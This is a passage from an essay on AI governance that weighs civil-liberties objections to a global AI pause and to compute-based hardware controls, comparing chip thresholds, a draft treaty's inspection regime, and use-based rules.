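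The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects on political grounds that a worldwide pause would need the consent of rival governments that distrust each other and would each gain by cheating. It argues that better ways to verify compliance would not give them a reason to join. It also notes that the US government treated encryption as a weapon and spent decades trying to keep strong versions from the public.

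Supporters of hardware rules accept part of this. GovAI's summary of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* acknowledges that governments could use control over computing to violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and that "some things are better ungoverned". They reply that a rule can cover large groups of specialized chips and exempt other computers. Very few individuals own 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable.

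The strength of Mueller's objection therefore depends on the limit. A rule like the executive order's would apply to about 150 sites, mostly owned by large companies, and would hardly affect anyone else's computing. A rule with a limit of 16 H100e would apply to thousands of universities and businesses.

The draft treaty fits Mueller's prediction that control would spread from chips to the rest of computing. Under it, inspectors would review the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and governments would restrict research into better methods. Barnett's suggestion about internet providers would extend control to networks. Scher and colleagues regard these measures as necessary because a limit on chips alone would not last.

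Rules on particular uses of AI avoid most of this intrusion, but they usually take effect only after someone has trained a model and begun to use it. That is soon enough if the main dangers come from how people use AI and governments can respond in time, but too late if some models are dangerous as soon as they exist, as Barnett and Scher and colleagues believe.
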